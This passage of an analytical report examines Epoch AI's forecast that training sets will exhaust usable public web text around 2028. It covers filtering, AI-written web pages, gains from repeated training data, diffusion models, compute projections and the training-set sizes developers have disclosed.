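Rare facts are harder to test. Mohri and colleagues searched raw Common Crawl text for documents matching the keywords of exam questions in four subjects, including astronomy and medical genetics, and had a language model judge whether the documents supported or contradicted the correct answers. On average, two to six documents supported the correct answer to a question, and fewer than 0.25 contradicted it. Raw pages therefore contain answers to fairly specialised questions, and those answers are rarely wrong. The researchers did not report how many of those pages a filter would have removed, or whether the same facts also appear on pages it would have kept.

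A developer with a fixed budget has to leave some text out, and every step in FineWeb improved the models. These are good reasons to filter for the abilities that the benchmarks measure. But Penedo and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only academic benchmarks, and a school-level science exam won't show whether a model has lost an obscure fact about a small town. The usable share is probably larger for a developer who wants a model to know such things, or to work well in many languages. Even that developer has little use for spam or repeated copies of the same licence agreement.

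### Pages written by AI

Since late 2022, web crawls have also collected more and more AI-written text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots going back to 2019 and estimated that 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. It was 33% for pages entirely in English and 17% for pages with no English, and 30% on .com sites compared with about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. The share was highest on sites with few links from well-connected sites.

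A Pew Research Center study from the same month, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages from July 2026, a much lower figure. Both teams sampled Common Crawl and used the Open Pangram detector.

Part of the gap arises because Bestvater and colleagues counted the pages that the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for its mistakes. In its simplest form, the correction is

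$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

where *p* is the true share of AI pages, *q* the share flagged, *s* the fraction of AI pages that the detector catches and *f* the fraction of human pages that it flags by mistake. Open Pangram caught about 72% of fully AI-written English text in one benchmark test, and it flagged about 1% of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT. With those values, Pew's 10% becomes 13%, still far below 33%.

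The rest of the gap probably comes from how the teams prepared the text and chose the pages. Visokay and colleagues, for instance, excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. The two studies suggest that between a tenth and a third of English pages contain AI text.

The figures for other languages are less reliable, since the detector caught only 36% of AI text in non-English tests. It also wrongly flagged 28.5% of pages from before 2022 that mixed English with another language, possibly because of site templates.

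Bestvater and colleagues put the AI share at 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release. This is only a rough guide to new pages in general, because Pew Research Center found publication dates on just 10% to 15% of pages, and those aren't a random sample.

AI-written pages reduce the amount of human text that each new crawl adds. If a third of new text is AI-written, a web that grows by 9% a year gains only 6% in human text. Developers still have the human text they have already collected, and crawls from before 2023 contain very little AI text.

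Developers can use older crawls or try to filter out the AI text. Olmo 3's web data stops at the end of 2024, when Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 11% of pages contained AI text. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reports that it removed auto-generated and templated pages from the web data for its V4 model.

Detectors can remove only some of the AI text. If a developer ran Open Pangram on 1,000 English pages, 328 of which contained AI text, it would catch 72% of those, removing 236 and missing 92. It would also remove about 30 human pages if it wrongly flagged 4.5% of them, its error rate on the pre-2022 English pages in Visokay and colleagues' sample. About one in eight of the remaining pages would still contain AI text. In other languages, the detector would miss nearly two thirds of the AI pages.

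## How far repeated text can stand in for new text

Developers can train a model on the same text more than once. A model doesn't learn everything it can from a page on the first pass, so a second pass still improves its predictions, though less than the same amount of new text would. A fixed collection of text can therefore provide more useful training than its token count suggests, and Epoch AI's forecast has to account for this.

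The allowance comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on subsets of a cleaned-up web collection called C4. Some models saw their text once and others many times, in extreme cases up to 1,500 times. The researchers then fitted a formula for how much new text the repeated text was worth:

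$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

*U* is the number of distinct tokens, and *R* is the number of repeats (passes minus one). *D′* is the effective amount of data, meaning the amount of new text that would produce an equally good model in a single pass. The constant *R\** measures how slowly repeated text loses value. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate it at about 15, so after 15 repeats, another pass is worth about 37% as much as new text.

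For four passes, *R* is 3 and the formula gives

$$D' = U\left[1 + 15\left(1 - e^{-3/15}\right)\right] \approx 3.7\,U$$

so four passes are almost as good as having four times as much text. For 40 passes, *R* is 39 and the effective data comes to 14.9 times *U*. By then each pass adds very little, since the fortieth is worth only 8% as much as new text. However many passes a developer makes, the total never exceeds 16 times *U*.

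The four-pass figure has good support. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model that made a single pass over 178 billion distinct tokens. The 40-pass figure has much weaker support. Under the formula, repeated text can stop helping but can never make a model worse, yet Muennighoff and colleagues found that some models, including ones trained for 44 passes, got worse partway through training.

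### Assembling the effective stock

Villalobos and colleagues derived a maximum gain of between 3 and 15 times from this work, then cut the upper end to 5. They reasoned that developers usually make one to four passes and that a gain of 15 would require a very inefficient training run. Forty passes take 40 times as much computation as one. By the formula, a gain of 3 takes just over three passes and a gain of 5 takes between five and six. The cap is therefore a judgement about how much computation developers will consider worthwhile, and developers could exceed it if new text became scarce enough.

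If 25% of the indexed web's raw text is worth training on (within Epoch AI's range of 10% to 40%) and the gain from repetition is 3, the effective stock is

$$510\text{T} \times 0.25 \times 3 \approx 380\text{T tokens}$$

Villalobos and colleagues estimate around 400T. Using the geometric mean of each range gives almost the same result (20% of 510T, multiplied by 3.9, is 395T).

About 130T of the 380T is distinct text. The other 250T is an estimate of how much new text repeated training on it would replace. With a gain of 5 the stock would be 640T, and with no gain it would be 130T, so the forecast depends heavily on whether repetition works as well for the largest models as it did in the 2023 experiments.

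### When another pass does harm

A model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise its exact wording and gets worse at predicting other text. Several groups have tried to account for this overfitting in the formulas.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters. The models made up to 16 passes over samples of FineWeb, and the samples used for repetition held at most 800 million tokens. The researchers counted repeated tokens as if they were new in the equation of Hoffmann and colleagues, then added a penalty to the loss:

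$$P \cdot R \cdot \frac{N}{U}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *P* is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and model size, and shrinks as the amount of distinct text grows. This simple version explained 95% of the variation in loss among models trained for more than one pass, compared with 58% for the 2023 formula. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted the 2023 formula to their own models, they got an *R\** of about 8 instead of 15.

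Weight decay, a setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step, discourages memorising. Using ten times the usual amount cut the penalty from repetition by about 70% and raised *R\** to 14. It also made models worse when they saw the text only once, so it helps only when text is scarce relative to computation.

Lovelace and colleagues also disagreed with Muennighoff and colleagues about how to use extra computation when the amount of text is fixed. The 2023 paper had recommended using most of it for additional passes. In one test with 500 million distinct tokens, the 2023 formula gave a model with 950 million parameters and seven passes. The new formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and that model was clearly better, with a perplexity of 17.7 against 19.3 (lower is better). Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the 2023 paper's starting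 equation, which came from another group's training runs and fitted the 2023 paper's own single-pass runs poorly. With the equation refitted, the 2023 data also favoured larger models and fewer passes.

Qin and colleagues dropped the assumption that *R\** is constant. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and found that repetition helps less as models grow and as they get more text per parameter. In their fit, making a model ten times larger while keeping the text per parameter the same lowers *R\** by about 60%. They concluded that the common advice to make four passes suits only models of around 3 billion parameters with about 20 tokens per parameter, and that larger models should be trained with fewer passes.

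In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that having less text raises the loss more for larger models. They tested models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 million to 400 million distinct tokens. In the equation of Hoffmann and colleagues, the increase is the same whatever the model's size. Xu and colleagues proposed a formula in which the effects of model size and amount of text interact. Fitted to the smaller datasets, it predicted the results for 400 million tokens with about a fifth of the earlier equation's error. If the pattern continues at larger scales, a shortage of new text will raise the loss most for the largest models.

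### Learning more from the same text

Other researchers have changed the training method to get more from a fixed amount of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could become with limited text and unlimited computation. Their main corpus had only 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, too many passes over the text or too many parameters made the models worse, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

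The researchers then tuned the weight decay separately for each model size. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this tuning, larger models consistently performed better than smaller ones. The best single model matched what the ordinary method would have achieved with 2.1 times as much text.

Combining models in an ensemble brought more gains. An ensemble averages the predictions of several models that differ only in their random starting values and the order in which they see the text. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, combined this way, were worth 3.75 times as much text. The paper's headline estimate, that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times more data to match the new one, assumes infinitely many, infinitely large models. The ordinary method already used as many passes over the text as helped, so all these gains come on top of the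 gain from plain repetition.

An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, because every member has to process every request. Kim and colleagues avoided this by training a single small model on a mixture of the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight models. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of its size.

Kim and colleagues repeated the main experiment with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and estimated a gain of more than five times each time. Their fitted curves also imply that the gain would persist with more text, though they expected the fits to be noisy. A test on an existing model was less clear-cut. They trained Llama 3.2 3B further on mathematical text, and an ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens scored slightly higher than a single model trained on the full 73 billion (40.6% against 39.2%).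 However, the single model used settings from an earlier paper, and part of the ensemble's gain came from a smaller batch size. Stronger weight decay, which was important in the main experiment, did not help here.

Xu and colleagues tried an addition that needs less compute. They trained the model on each passage and on a copy with some tokens hidden at random, which makes memorising harder. On top of strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

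### Diffusion language models

Nearly all large language models are autoregressive, meaning that they predict each token from the ones before it. A diffusion language model is instead trained on passages with a random share of the tokens hidden, which it predicts from the text on both sides. Different tokens are hidden on each pass, so repeating a passage gives the model a new prediction task.

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models on between 25 million and 100 million distinct tokens, for up to 800 passes. They fitted the 2023 formula to both and found an *R\** of about 500 for diffusion models and about 31 for autoregressive models. They estimated that repeated text was nearly as good as new text for up to 100 passes with diffusion models and about four with autoregressive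 models. With 100 million tokens, the best diffusion model reached a loss of 3.55 after 500 passes, while the best autoregressive model reached 3.71 after 50.

In larger experiments, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found that a diffusion model with 1 billion parameters learned about as much from 0.5 billion distinct tokens as an autoregressive model of the same size did from 1.5 billion. In a bigger test, they trained a diffusion model and an autoregressive model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, for about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python code, and the diffusion model overtook the autoregressive one on coding benchmarks. Autoregressive models also tolerated some repetition, since those trained for ten passes over 10 billion tokens were only slightly worse than those trained for a single pass over 96 billion.

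In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, the same group (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a diffusion model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion distinct tokens can make about 1,100 passes over its data before its loss rises. That figure is an extrapolation. Testing it would take about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the estimate of GPT-4's training compute that Villalobos and colleagues cite, even though the model is fairly small.

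Much of the advantage may have little to do with diffusion. Prabhudesai and colleagues used the usual weight decay in their comparisons, which is too weak for autoregressive models that see the same text many times. When Xu and colleagues compared models with 257 million parameters at that setting, diffusion had a loss of 3.60, against 3.88 for the autoregressive model. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound, so the two are roughly level. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the benefit to hiding tokens, and reports that autoregressive models can match or beat diffusion if they use weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training.

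Prabhudesai and colleagues had tested and rejected a similar explanation. Hiding tokens did not help their autoregressive models, whereas training them to predict tokens in many different orders did. But these tests also used ordinary weight decay, so the results of Xu and colleagues are a better guide to what a well-tuned autoregressive model can do.

Diffusion models also need more computation. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimated that the computation at which diffusion overtakes autoregressive models grows roughly as *U*^2.17, where *U* is the number of distinct tokens, so ten times more distinct text requires about 150 times more computation. Extending their formula to 100T distinct tokens gives about 5 × 10³² FLOP, which is 10,000 times the 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP that Villalobos and colleagues expected a model to use when it reached the effective stock. Diffusion is therefore more promising for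 small collections, such as medical records or text in a rare language, than for the whole web.

### Whether the gains carry over to frontier models

All these experiments are far smaller than the training run in the forecast, which would use about 130 trillion distinct tokens and, at 20 tokens per parameter, a model with about 20 trillion parameters. That run would use about 3,000 times as much distinct text as the four-pass test by Muennighoff and colleagues, 80,000 times as much as the largest corpus in the main experiments by Kim and colleagues, and over a million times as much as the largest corpus Prabhudesai and colleagues used to fit their formula.

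The gains that Kim and colleagues found would also be very hard to reproduce with the whole web because they require so much computation. Their five-model ensemble had 35 parameters for every distinct token, whereas the usual rule is one parameter per 20 tokens. Training on 130T tokens with the same proportions and number of passes would take over 1,000 times the computation that Villalobos and colleagues expected. Even Kim and colleagues' best single model, which doubled the value of the text, would take about 100 times the expected amount. Developers could use part of the method with less computation, but a fivefold gain at the scale of the web is unlikely by 2028.

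The formulas fitted to small models give conflicting results for large ones. For a model with 20 trillion parameters and 130T distinct training tokens, the formula of Qin and colleagues gives an *R\** of 0.09. Repetition could then add at most 9% to the value of the text, so the effective stock would be about 140T tokens instead of 380T.

That is an extrapolation to a model 33,000 times larger than any in the fit, and it looks too pessimistic when checked against a much nearer case. For the 8.7-billion-parameter model in the 2023 experiments, the formula gives a gain of 2.7 from four passes. With the other constants in Qin and colleagues' fit, the loss should have been about 2% higher than with new text, but it was only 0.5% higher. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different text, but it suggests that repeated text loses value more slowly than the formula predicts.

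The penalty formula of Lovelace and colleagues is also inconclusive, because its result depends on which experiments supply the constants. With constants from their own models, going from one pass to three at the scale of the forecast would raise the loss by 0.007 through overfitting and lower it by only 0.002 through extra training, so repetition would do harm. With the constants they fitted to the 2023 experiments, overfitting would add only 0.001 and extra training would remove 0.006, so repetition would help.

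A gain of about 3 is still a reasonable central estimate, because the largest direct test supports it. The case for 5 is weaker, because a gain that large requires more passes over the data than that test included. The studies from 2026 also give some reason to expect smaller gains for very large models. If the gain is close to 1, the usable web would run short at about a third of the size Epoch AI projected.

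### Distinct tokens and repeated tokens

Epoch AI adjusts its estimate of the stock of text for repetition, but doesn't adjust the sizes of training datasets. Taken literally, full use would therefore require a training set of about 380T distinct tokens, while the indexed web has only about 130T worth training on. A developer who collected all 130T would still fall well short of full use on Epoch AI's chart, and could reach it only by adding other text.

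One remedy is to count distinct tokens on both sides. The limit is then 130T, which training sets growing 2.4 times a year would reach about 15 months sooner than 380T. The other is to keep the limit at 380T and adjust training set sizes upward for repetition. Half of Villalobos and colleagues' projection of dataset sizes already comes close to this, because it is based on expected computation, which depends on how many tokens a model processes, including repeats. For up to four passes, that number is close to the effective amount of data, so the comparison is nearly fair for that half.

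If repeated text counts towards both the effective stock and a developer's training data, the developer could match that stock with much less distinct text than the usable web contains. The table applies the 2023 formula, with *R\** at 15, to a target of 380T effective tokens.

| Passes | Value of each distinct token | Distinct text needed | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 380T | 380T |
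| 4 | 3.7 | 102T | 409T |
| 8 | 6.6 | 58T | 461T |
| 16 | 10.5 | 36T | 580T |
| 40 | 14.9 | 26T | 1,020T |

With 16 passes, 36T distinct tokens would be enough to stand in for 380T new ones. Those 36T tokens are less than 30% of the usable text and about 7% of the indexed web. For a model of a given size, training would take about 50% more computation than a single pass over 380T new tokens, but a developer might well accept that if the new tokens did not exist. The forecast, read as a claim about quantity, would then be true even though the model had not been trained on most of the usable web.

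This depends on *R\** staying near 15 for very large models. If it is 8, as Lovelace and colleagues found with ordinary weight decay, 16 passes would require about 50T distinct tokens, which is still well within the supply. If Qin and colleagues' formula holds at this scale, no number of passes would be enough, because the developer would need over 350T distinct tokens and the usable web has only about 130T.

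## How the date of 2028 is calculated

Villalobos and colleagues estimated when training sets would match the effective stock of text by projecting the size of training sets in two ways, from past growth and from the computation developers are likely to have. They gave the two projections equal weight.

### Extending the past trend

For the first projection, Villalobos and colleagues measured how fast training sets grew across about 80 language models released between 2010 and 2024. The sets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year (0.38 orders of magnitude), with a 95% range of 1.9 to 3.0 (0.27 to 0.48 orders of magnitude). The projection starts from about 10T tokens in 2024.

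That average includes large jumps. In Epoch AI's list of notable models, training data grew from about 1 billion words for OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018 to several hundred billion for GPT-3 two years later. It stayed flat through the end of 2021, then rose about fiftyfold by the release of Llama 3 in April 2024. Part of that last jump was a one-time correction as developers moved to the Chinchilla ratio.

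### Working from computation

The second projection starts from the amount of computation and works out how much text would make the best use of it. A training run with *N* parameters and *D* tokens takes about *C* = 6*ND* operations, and the Chinchilla rule sets *N* = *D*/20. Substituting this gives

$$C = 6 \times \frac{D}{20} \times D = 0.3\,D^{2}$$

and therefore

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20C}{6}}$$

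Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from July 2024, took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The formula gives 11T to 12T tokens for a run of that size, close to the first projection's starting point of 10T.

The amount of training text, *D*, grows with the square root of computation, *C*. In June 2024 Epoch AI estimated that training computation was growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, which means that text grows by a factor of 2.0 to 2.2. This is a little slower than the past trend of 2.4 a year. With a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, that trend could continue only if computation grew by a factor of 5.8 a year.

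The combined forecast takes half of its simulated futures from the projection based on the past trend and half from the projection based on computation. This keeps the full spread of both, whereas averaging them year by year would make the result look more certain than either projection justifies. The equal weights are a judgement and are not derived from the data.

### The crossing by hand

Anyone can reproduce the median date with a calculator. If training sets start at *D*₀ and grow by a factor *g* each year, they reach a fixed stock *S* after

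$$t = \frac{\ln(S/D_0)}{\ln g}$$

years. Going from 10T to 400T is a fortyfold increase, so

$$t = \frac{\ln 40}{\ln 2.4} \approx 4.2 \text{ years}$$

Counting from the start of 2024, that is early 2028. A compute-optimal model trained on that much text would need

$$C = 0.3 \times (4 \times 10^{14})^{2} \approx 5 \times 10^{28} \text{ FLOP}$$

or more than 2,000 times the computation that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to reach this level in 2028.

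Later figures for computation still point to 2028. Epoch AI's more recent estimate is that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4 to 6. The largest training run it knew of at the time used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. At 5 times a year, another hundredfold increase would take 2.9 years, which gives mid-2028. Growth of 4 times a year would give late 2028, and 6 times a year would give early 2028.

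This check assumes that pretraining uses all the computation. Developers now also spend computation on reasoning training, which uses very little human text because the model practises on problems and learns from its own attempts. If pretraining used half the computation, the formula would require 29% less text, and full use would come about five months later. If it used a tenth, the delay would be about 17 months.

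Hardware probably won't prevent the crossing. In August 2024, Epoch AI judged that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that electricity would be the most likely limit on anything larger. For a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the formula gives about 820T tokens, twice the effective stock.

### Changing one input at a time

The table uses the same hand calculation and changes one input in each row. Dates are in decimal years, so 2028.2 is March 2028.

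| Input changed | Date of full use | Shift in years |
|---|---|---|
| None (400T stock, 10T start, growth of 2.4 times a year) | 2028.2 | |
| Stock of 100T | 2026.6 | −1.6 |
| Stock of 130T (no gain from repetition) | 2026.9 | −1.3 |
| Stock of 1,000T | 2029.3 | +1.0 |
| Stock growing by 10% a year | 2028.7 | +0.5 |
| Start of 15T, the size of Llama 3's training set | 2027.8 | −0.5 |
| Growth of 1.8 times a year | 2030.3 | +2.1 |
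| Growth of 3.0 times a year | 2027.4 | −0.9 |
| Overtraining by 5 times | 2027.3 | −0.9 |
| Overtraining by 100 times | 2025.6 | −2.6 |

The 100T and 1,000T rows are the ends of the 90% range that Villalobos and colleagues give for the effective stock. The second stock is ten times the first, but its date is only 2.6 years later, because training sets that grow 2.4-fold a year grow tenfold in that time. Doubling the stock delays the date by less than ten months. Villalobos and colleagues similarly expected text from closed platforms and private messages to delay a shortage by only about a year and a half.

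An error in the growth rate changes the date more than an error in the stock of data, because it compounds every year. Cutting growth by a quarter, from 2.4 to 1.8 times a year, delays the date by two years. The stock would have to be six times larger to delay it as much.

Over the published ranges, though, the two inputs affect the date about equally. Raising growth from 1.9 to 3.0 times a year also shifts the date by 2.6 years. But that range covers only the uncertainty in measuring past growth, and the trend may not last. If training sets grew by 30% a year from 2024, they would not reach 400T until 2038.

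Setting both inputs to their extremes roughly reproduces the published interval. A stock of 100T with growth of 3.0 times a year gives early 2026, and a stock of 1,000T with growth of 1.9 times a year gives 2031. Both inputs should rarely be extreme at once, yet Villalobos and colleagues gave the interval from 2026 to 2032 only an 80% probability, so the rest of the uncertainty must come from other inputs, such as future computation.

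Epoch AI's estimates of past growth also differ. The June 2024 paper put it at 2.4 times a year and a 2025 report at 2.7, while a page with data up to August 2025 gives 3.7. In the hand calculation, a rate of 2.7 gives late 2027 and 3.7 gives late 2026. The choice of models probably explains much of the gap. The list behind the highest figure includes many small academic models from the 2010s, some trained on less than a million words, and starting from such small datasets makes the trend look steeper.

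### Overtraining

Overtraining brings the date forward because, with computation held fixed, the amount of text needed rises with the square root of the ratio of tokens to parameters. At 100 times the Chinchilla ratio, a developer needs ten times as much text. Overtraining also means that a smaller training run can use up the stock. At five times the Chinchilla ratio, a model could use 400T tokens with about 10²⁸ FLOP, a fifth of the compute-optimal figure.

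To estimate how far developers might go, Villalobos and colleagues built a simple model of an AI company that maximises profit:

$$\text{profit} = I(P - 2N) - 6ND$$

The company sells *I* tokens of output at a price *P*, measured in units of computation. Each token it sells costs 2*N* operations to produce, and training costs 6*ND*. Training and serving customers have to fit within one computing budget. Demand depends on quality and price:

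$$I = I_0\,L^{-r}P^{-h}$$

where *L* is the part of the model's prediction error that more training could remove. A larger *r* means that customers care more about quality, and a larger *h* means that they care more about price.

With *r* = 7 and *h* = 1.1, the most profitable model is close to the Chinchilla ratio. Raising *h* to 2 gives about five times that ratio. With *r* = 10 and *h* = 2.4, the company overtrains by about 100 times at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and by more as its compute grows. In Villalobos and colleagues' projections, overtraining by five times brings full use forward to 2027, and overtraining by 100 times to 2025.

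These values of *r* and *h* are illustrative; Villalobos and colleagues did not estimate them from sales data. They also left out the cost of gathering text, which would rise as developers neared the end of the supply. The incentive to overtrain should therefore weaken just when developers are projected to use the last of the stock, and the 2025 date was always the least plausible of the three.

A one-time increase in the ratio of training tokens to parameters brings the date forward, but a continuing increase also makes training sets grow faster. Among models with downloadable weights, the ratio had been growing by a factor of 3.1 a year. If frontier models did the same while computation grew by a factor of 4.5 a year, their training sets would grow by a factor of √(4.5 × 3.1), or 3.7, a year and reach 400T tokens in late 2026. That growth could not last long, because a model that is too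 small gains little from more text.

Once text is scarce, developers can also train ever larger models on the same amount. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this would require 100 to 1,000 times more computation and could sustain progress, at a falling rate, for three to six more years. Even if developers reach full use of public text in 2028, models could keep improving into the 2030s without any new source of text.

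### How the date has moved

The 2028 date replaced an earlier one. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) divided text into high and low quality. High-quality text meant books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia, code and carefully filtered web pages. Low-quality text was everything else, mostly what ordinary users write online. The paper predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050.

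Later accounts give different years for the first forecast, partly because Villalobos and colleagues worded it in several ways in the original paper. The median exhaustion date for high-quality text was mid-2024 when projected from past growth and early 2024 when projected from computation. Both 90% ranges ended in 2025, which explains the headline "before 2026". They also wrote that exhaustion would likely come between 2023 and 2027. In 2024, they summarized the forecast as "by 2024", which matches the medians best.

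A hand calculation with the 2022 inputs gives a later date than those medians. The paper put the high-quality stock at 9 trillion words and the largest training set at 2 trillion, with training sets doubling in size every 15.8 months. At that rate, the largest training set would match the stock in August 2025.

*Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (Quach, 2024) reported that by April 2024 Epoch AI was preparing to revise the 2024 date, even as Stanford's new AI Index repeated it. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, told Quach that there would still be enough public text "five or six years from now", because training only on high-quality text now seemed less important.

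Villalobos and colleagues published the new forecast in June and gave two reasons for the change. The RefinedWeb results led them to raise their estimate of good text fivefold, and allowing for training on the same text more than once multiplied it by another two to five. These changes raise the old stock of about 10T tokens to between 100T and 250T, so they don't fully account for the new figure of 300T to 400T.

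| Published | Stock of text | Growth of training sets | Date of full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022, high-quality text | 9 trillion words | 1.7 times a year | 2024 (headline: before 2026) |
| November 2022, low-quality text | 70 trillion to 70,000 trillion words | 1.7 times a year | 2030 to 2050 |
| June 2024 | 300T to 400T tokens | 2.4 times a year | 2028 (80% range: 2026 to 2032) |
| August 2024 | 500T tokens | 2 times a year | about 2029 |
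| 2025 | 100T to 1,000T tokens | 2.7 times a year | possibly before 2030 |

Epoch AI reached its August 2024 figure through a simplified calculation, comparing the largest known training sets, at 15T tokens, with the whole indexed web, at about 500T. Training on 30 times more text requires a model 30 times larger, and so 900 times more computation, which takes about five years to reach if computation grows fourfold each year. The calculation leaves out filtering and repetition, but these nearly cancel in the estimate of the effective stock.

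Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, kept the estimated stock of public human text at 100T to 1,000T tokens. It gave no single year for when training would use all of that text, but projected that frontier runs could do so before 2030, especially if developers overtrain. It also projected slower growth in human-written training data, because reasoning training uses so little of it. For DeepSeek's R1 model, it estimated that tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems led to trillions of tokens of generated text.

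### How far to trust the date

The 2022 forecast came true in one sense. Llama 3's 15T training tokens exceeded the 2022 estimate of the high-quality stock, about 10T, in April 2024, close to the forecast's median date. Yet Meta had not run out of good text, because developers were using much more of the web than the 2022 definition of high quality allowed. Developers could also pass the limit in the current forecast without running out if they find another kind of text, or other data, that works as well.

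The timing was also partly luck. At the growth rate assumed in 2022, the largest training set would have held about 5.5T tokens by April 2024, so training sets had grown much faster than expected. The 90% range for the high-quality stock went no higher than 17 trillion words, or about 21T tokens, while the effective stock in the 2024 paper is at least 14 times that. The two estimates measure different things, since only the later one includes repetition. This difference shows the main weakness of the published ranges, which is that they cover errors in measuring a given kind of text, while the largest revision came from changing which text counted.

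The date moved by only four years, even though the stock estimate grew 30 to 40 times. As the hand calculation predicts, the date is not very sensitive to the size of the stock, so "around the end of the decade" is a fairly robust answer as long as training sets keep growing at the past rate. The later estimates add little support, because they come from the same organisation and rely on largely the same estimates of the stock. Epoch AI did not treat the crossing as the end of progress. In 2022, when its forecast for high-quality text was only two years away, Villalobos et al. polled some colleagues and put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training computation by 2040 at about 20%.

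The growth rate is the least certain figure, for the reason given in *AI in 2030*. If training sets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year until the start of 2026, they would hold 58T tokens at that point. If growth then slowed to a factor of 1.5 a year, as developers moved computation into reasoning training, they would not reach 400T until late 2030.

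## What models released since the forecast were trained on

Since Epoch AI published its forecast in June 2024, developers have disclosed training sets of up to 45 trillion tokens. That is three times the size of Llama 3's, but less than half of what growth of 2.4 times a year would have produced by mid-2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish figures for their leading models, so the largest training sets may not be among those disclosed.

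### The disclosed training sets

*Synthetic Pretraining Tracker* (Tramel, 2026) collects developers' own statements about models released up to February 2026. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on one of those models. Figures for later models come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, and the announcement of Inkling by Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up.

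| Model | Released | Tokens | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (Meta) | April 2024 | 15T | Text |
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 18T | Text |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 14.8T | Text, including code |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | April 2025 | about 40T | Text, images and video |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | May 2025 | 36T | Text in 119 languages and dialects |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 15.5T | Web text, code, mathematics, reference material |
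| Trinity Large (Arcee AI) | early 2026 | 17T | Text, much of it synthetic |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | February 2026 | 28.5T | No breakdown |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 33T | Web pages, code, mathematics, long documents |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft) | June 2026 | 30T | Human-written text, over half of it code |
| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan) | June 2026 | over 35T | No breakdown |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines Lab) | July 2026 | 45T | Text, images, audio and video |

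For the first year, the largest training sets kept up with the forecast. At the forecast growth rate of 2.4 times a year, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would have grown to 36 trillion by April 2025. Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 were released at about that time, with 40 trillion and 36 trillion. Growth then slowed. Inkling, released 15 months after Scout, had a training set only an eighth larger.

Many developers still train on much less. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the Korean company SK Telecom trained a model released in August 2026 on about 8.2T tokens, most of which came from the previous version. In the same month, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B* (2026) reported over 20T tokens.

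### Comparison with the trend

If training sets had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since Llama 3, they would have reached 86T tokens in April 2026 and 108T in July. DeepSeek V4, released in April, was trained on 33T tokens, and Inkling, released in July, on 45T, each about 40% of the trend.

Llama 3 was slightly ahead of the projection when Meta released it, so extrapolating from its 15T slightly overstates the gap. Starting from the projection's 10T at the beginning of 2024 gives 76T by April 2026 and 92T by July. Uncertainty in past growth is also too small to explain the gap. Even at 1.9 times a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, 15T would have grown to 54T by April and 64T by July.

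DeepSeek's two models give the cleanest measure of one developer's pace, because the company kept almost the same tokenizer and built V4's data on top of V3's. Its training set grew from 14.8T to 33T in 16 months, which is an annual growth factor of

$$g = \left(\frac{33}{14.8}\right)^{12/16} \approx 1.8$$

At that pace, DeepSeek would need another

$$t = \frac{\ln(400/33)}{\ln 1.8} \approx 4.2 \text{ years}$$

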